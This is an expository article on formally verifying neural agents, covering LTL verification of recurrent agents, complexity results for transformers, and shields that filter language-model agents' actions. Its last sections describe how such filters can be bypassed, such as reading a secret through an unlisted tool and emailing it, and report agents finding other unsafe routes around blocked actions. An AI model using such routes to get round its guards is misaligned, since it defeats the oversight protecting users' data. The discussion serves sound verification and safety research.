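*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a verifier for one or more neural agents in an uncertain environment. At each step, every agent receives an observation that may show only part of the environment's state. A recurrent function maps the observation and the agent's memory to an action and a new memory. The current state and all the agents' actions determine a set of possible next states, without probabilities.

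States, observations and memories are lists of real numbers, and all the functions must be piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. Properties, such as "the pole's angle is always at most 6 degrees", are LTL formulas built from linear inequalities about the environment's state.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for formulas that cover only a fixed number of future steps. As in bounded model checking, the verifier copies the variables for each step. It links the copies with linear inequalities and uses binary variables to record which case applies. The result is a mixed-integer linear program whose size grows in proportion to the number of steps. Deciding whether such a program has a solution is NP-complete.

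The decidability proof relies on a lemma that if two formulas are each decidable, so is their combination with "or". The lemma does not follow from deciding each formula separately, for the same reason as with "or" on explicit graphs. The theorem is still correct, because we can encode the negation of the whole formula in one program.

Without a limit on the number of steps, verification is undecidable. The proof uses the environment that copies the agent's action, and an earlier result that recurrent networks with exact arithmetic can simulate any program. Hosseini and colleagues point out that an earlier undecidability proof for agents without memory was wrong, because it tried to build a discontinuous function from ReLUs. A later result by Bournez and colleagues covers agents without memory, since their network stores everything in the state that the environment returns.

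### Bounds first, exact search second

The verifier first tries a fast method called bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every value the network computes. In the corridor example, u and v each lie between 0 and 3, so the method concludes that the speed lies between 0 and 6. These limits are correct, but they don't prove that the speed stays at or below 3, because the method does not take into account that u and v cannot both be large.

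The calculated limits can become looser with every step. Hosseini and colleagues describe a small recurrent network whose output is always 0, although the calculated upper limit rises from 1 to 2 to 3 over three steps. The method can prove that a property holds, but because the limits may be loose, a failed attempt does not show that the property is false.

If bound propagation fails, the verifier solves the exact mixed-integer program, using the propagated bounds to simplify it. For example, a unit whose input can never be negative is always active, so it needs no on/off variable.

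For properties without a time limit, the verifier has three methods, each of which may return "unknown":

- It can check a fixed number of steps. This can prove that a goal is always reached or find a run that enters a bad state.
- To show that an agent may never reach a goal, it can search for a run that avoids the goal and returns to exactly the same state and memory.
- To show that an agent always avoids bad states, it can search for an invariant.

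### What the experiments covered

Hosseini and colleagues tested small recurrent networks on four standard simulated tasks, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per check. In Cart Pole, an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced. The verifier checked whether the cart always stays within 1 unit of the centre and the pole within a given angle, for four angles from 4.5 to 18 degrees. For a network with two layers of 16 recurrent units, it proved the property for all four angles in 5 to 12 seconds each. For one layer of 16 units, it found a violation for every angle in under 3 seconds. For one layer of 32 units, two checks reached the time limit and another took more than two hours.

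In Pendulum, the property was that the agent eventually swings a pendulum close to upright, and the search covered up to 20 steps. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. Checks took at most about three minutes for networks with 10 recurrent units, but between 36 minutes and almost two hours for networks with 20. For networks with two layers of 10 units, three of the four checks ran out of time.

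The table compares the verifier's times on Lunar Lander, in seconds, with those of two earlier verifiers. The agent has two layers of 32 recurrent units, and the property to be verified is that the lander's angle is less than 6 degrees after a given number of steps. The method by Akintunde and colleagues (2019) unrolls the recurrent network into one large feedforward network, and the one by Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) encodes the recurrent network directly.

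| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | New verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 7 | timed out | 147.6 | 100.7 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the new verifier as around an order of magnitude faster than the previous best method for longer runs, but at ten steps it is only about four times as fast. The largest gains are in the first three steps, where bound propagation alone is often enough to decide the result.

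In Simple Spread, teams of two or four agents have to reach landmarks, and each agent is controlled by a network with two layers of 8 recurrent units. The time needed to verify their behaviour grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, which went up to nine.

The experiments used piecewise-linear approximations of the trigonometric functions in the simulated environments. A proof about an approximated environment applies to the original simulator only if the approximation includes every next state that the simulator allows.

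Later work studies the same kind of problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a neural feedback system by its starting states, possible disturbances, a time horizon, goal states and the unsafe states at each step. It checks such systems by branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases and discards those that bounds can settle. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) trains controllers to be easier to verify with approximate methods, another case of building an agent together with the evidence for its correctness.

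### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which read a sequence of symbols and use a mechanism called attention to look up information from other positions in it. The basic verification question is whether any input makes the network produce a given unwanted output.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) covers encoders, which read a whole text and return one result. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied a simplified transformer with "unique hard attention", where each position receives information from exactly one other position. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) covers state space models, which process text step by step with a memory, as recurrent networks do.

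| Model and precision | Input length | Does some input produce the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, exact numbers | unlimited | undecidable |
| Encoder, precision grows with the logarithm of the length | unlimited | undecidable |
| Encoder, exact numbers | at most n, counted at its full value | NP-complete |
| Encoder, exact numbers | at most n, in ordinary digits | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Encoder, fixed number of bits | unlimited | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
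| Unique hard attention | unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| State space model, number of bits given in ordinary digits | unlimited | in EXPSPACE |

The EXPSPACE result holds because some small transformers accept only extremely long inputs. Suppose the input has the form 0000a#0001b#0010a#…, where a binary number labels each letter. At every #, the network looks up the previous # and checks that the label has increased by one. With n-digit labels, a network of polynomial size can require 2ⁿ letters. If the labels then start again from zero, the network can look up the previous letter with the same label and compare the two letters. Successive rounds of labels can then record, step by step, the memory of a program that uses 2ⁿ cells. The shortest input that the network accepts may be doubly exponentially long.

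Bergsträßer and colleagues prove the upper bound by translating the transformer into an LTL formula that is at most exponentially longer, then testing whether the formula is satisfiable. The upper bound allows arbitrary fractions as weights, and the lower bound holds even for integers of fixed precision.

Practical transformers use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) notes that unique hard attention can capture everything that fixed-precision softmax transformers can. The EXPSPACE-hardness result therefore does not automatically apply to practical transformers. The same paper reports that verification is undecidable for C-RASP, a small programming language that matches softmax transformers whose precision is limited everywhere except inside the attention calculation.

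A deployed language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If the full value of this limit counts towards the size of the problem, an input that causes a bad output is a short counterexample, which we can check by running the model. The same is true of an agent that calls a language model at each step in a bounded environment, so checking an achievement or maintenance property is again in co-NP. The results for unlimited inputs do not rule this out. The search is still enormous, because with 100,000 possible symbols there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 symbols.

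### What is missing for language-model agents

To check a language-model agent formally, we need a finite model of its environment, a precise property and a fixed agent. For an agent that browses the web and writes to people, nobody has a realistic finite model of everything that could happen. A model in which the environment can reply with any text up to a certain length would be finite, but hardly any useful achievement property would hold in it, because the replies could always block the agent's progress.

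Often there is also no precise statement of the property to be verified. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safe behaviour of language-model agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a translation is wrong, a verifier may correctly prove a property other than the intended one.

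A fixed agent is the easiest of these inputs to provide. A particular version of a model, with its instructions and tools, is a definite program, and we can treat its random word choices as choices by the environment. But changing the model or its instructions creates a new agent that needs a new check. The program is also too large for existing tools. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that transformers remain largely out of reach for formal verification, whereas there is an annual competition for tools that verify feedforward networks.

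### Does hardness rule out assurance?

Some authors doubt, because of the complexity results, that formal methods can ever make advanced AI trustworthy. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the hardness of checking LTL formulas, ReLU networks and transformers as evidence of computational limits on verifying that an AI system is aligned, i.e. that it behaves as intended. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general verifier can be infallible, complete and tractable, because verification is undecidable for unrestricted programs and PSPACE-hard for finite systems.

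These results are a good reason not to expect one efficient method that gives a definite, correct answer for every agent. For finite systems, this conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that P differs from PSPACE. The results are less informative about any particular agent. They also don't rule out a fast verifier that is never wrong but sometimes answers "unknown", and developers can reject any agent that it cannot approve. In practice, the missing models and properties may be the larger obstacle, since a faster algorithm would not supply them.

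### Verifying the software around the model

Another approach leaves the language model unverified and proves properties of the software that carries out its actions. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the model as an adversary that may request anything, and verifies the scripts and the code that handles the model's requests. It recommends formal proofs mainly for a few high-impact abilities, such as making payments.

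Suppose an agent must never send an email after reading a secret file. A filter, often called a shield, can enforce this rule with two memory states that record whether the agent has read the file. Emails are harmless before the agent reads the file, and the filter blocks them all afterwards, so the rule holds for runs of any length, whatever model chooses the actions. In general, we can verify such properties by searching a graph that combines the filter's memory with a model of the environment. The graph includes every action that the filter allows, so the size of the language model does not affect the search.

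*Tether* (2026) applies this idea to a policy with 24 rules and many exceptions. One aim is to keep secret data out of the text that the agent's model reads. A language model tries to write a proof by induction on the length of the run. The proof assistant Lean then checks the proof, so users do not have to trust the model that wrote it.

The guarantee covers only what the filter can recognise. If a second tool can read the same secret file and the filter's rules don't mention that tool, the agent can still read the secret and email it.

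Blocking actions also works much better for maintenance than for achievement, because a filter can stop a payment but cannot make the agent finish a booking. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes existing policies that can require something to happen before an action but cannot require a follow-up action.

Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handled transactions. Filters blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main claims their lowest certainty rating.
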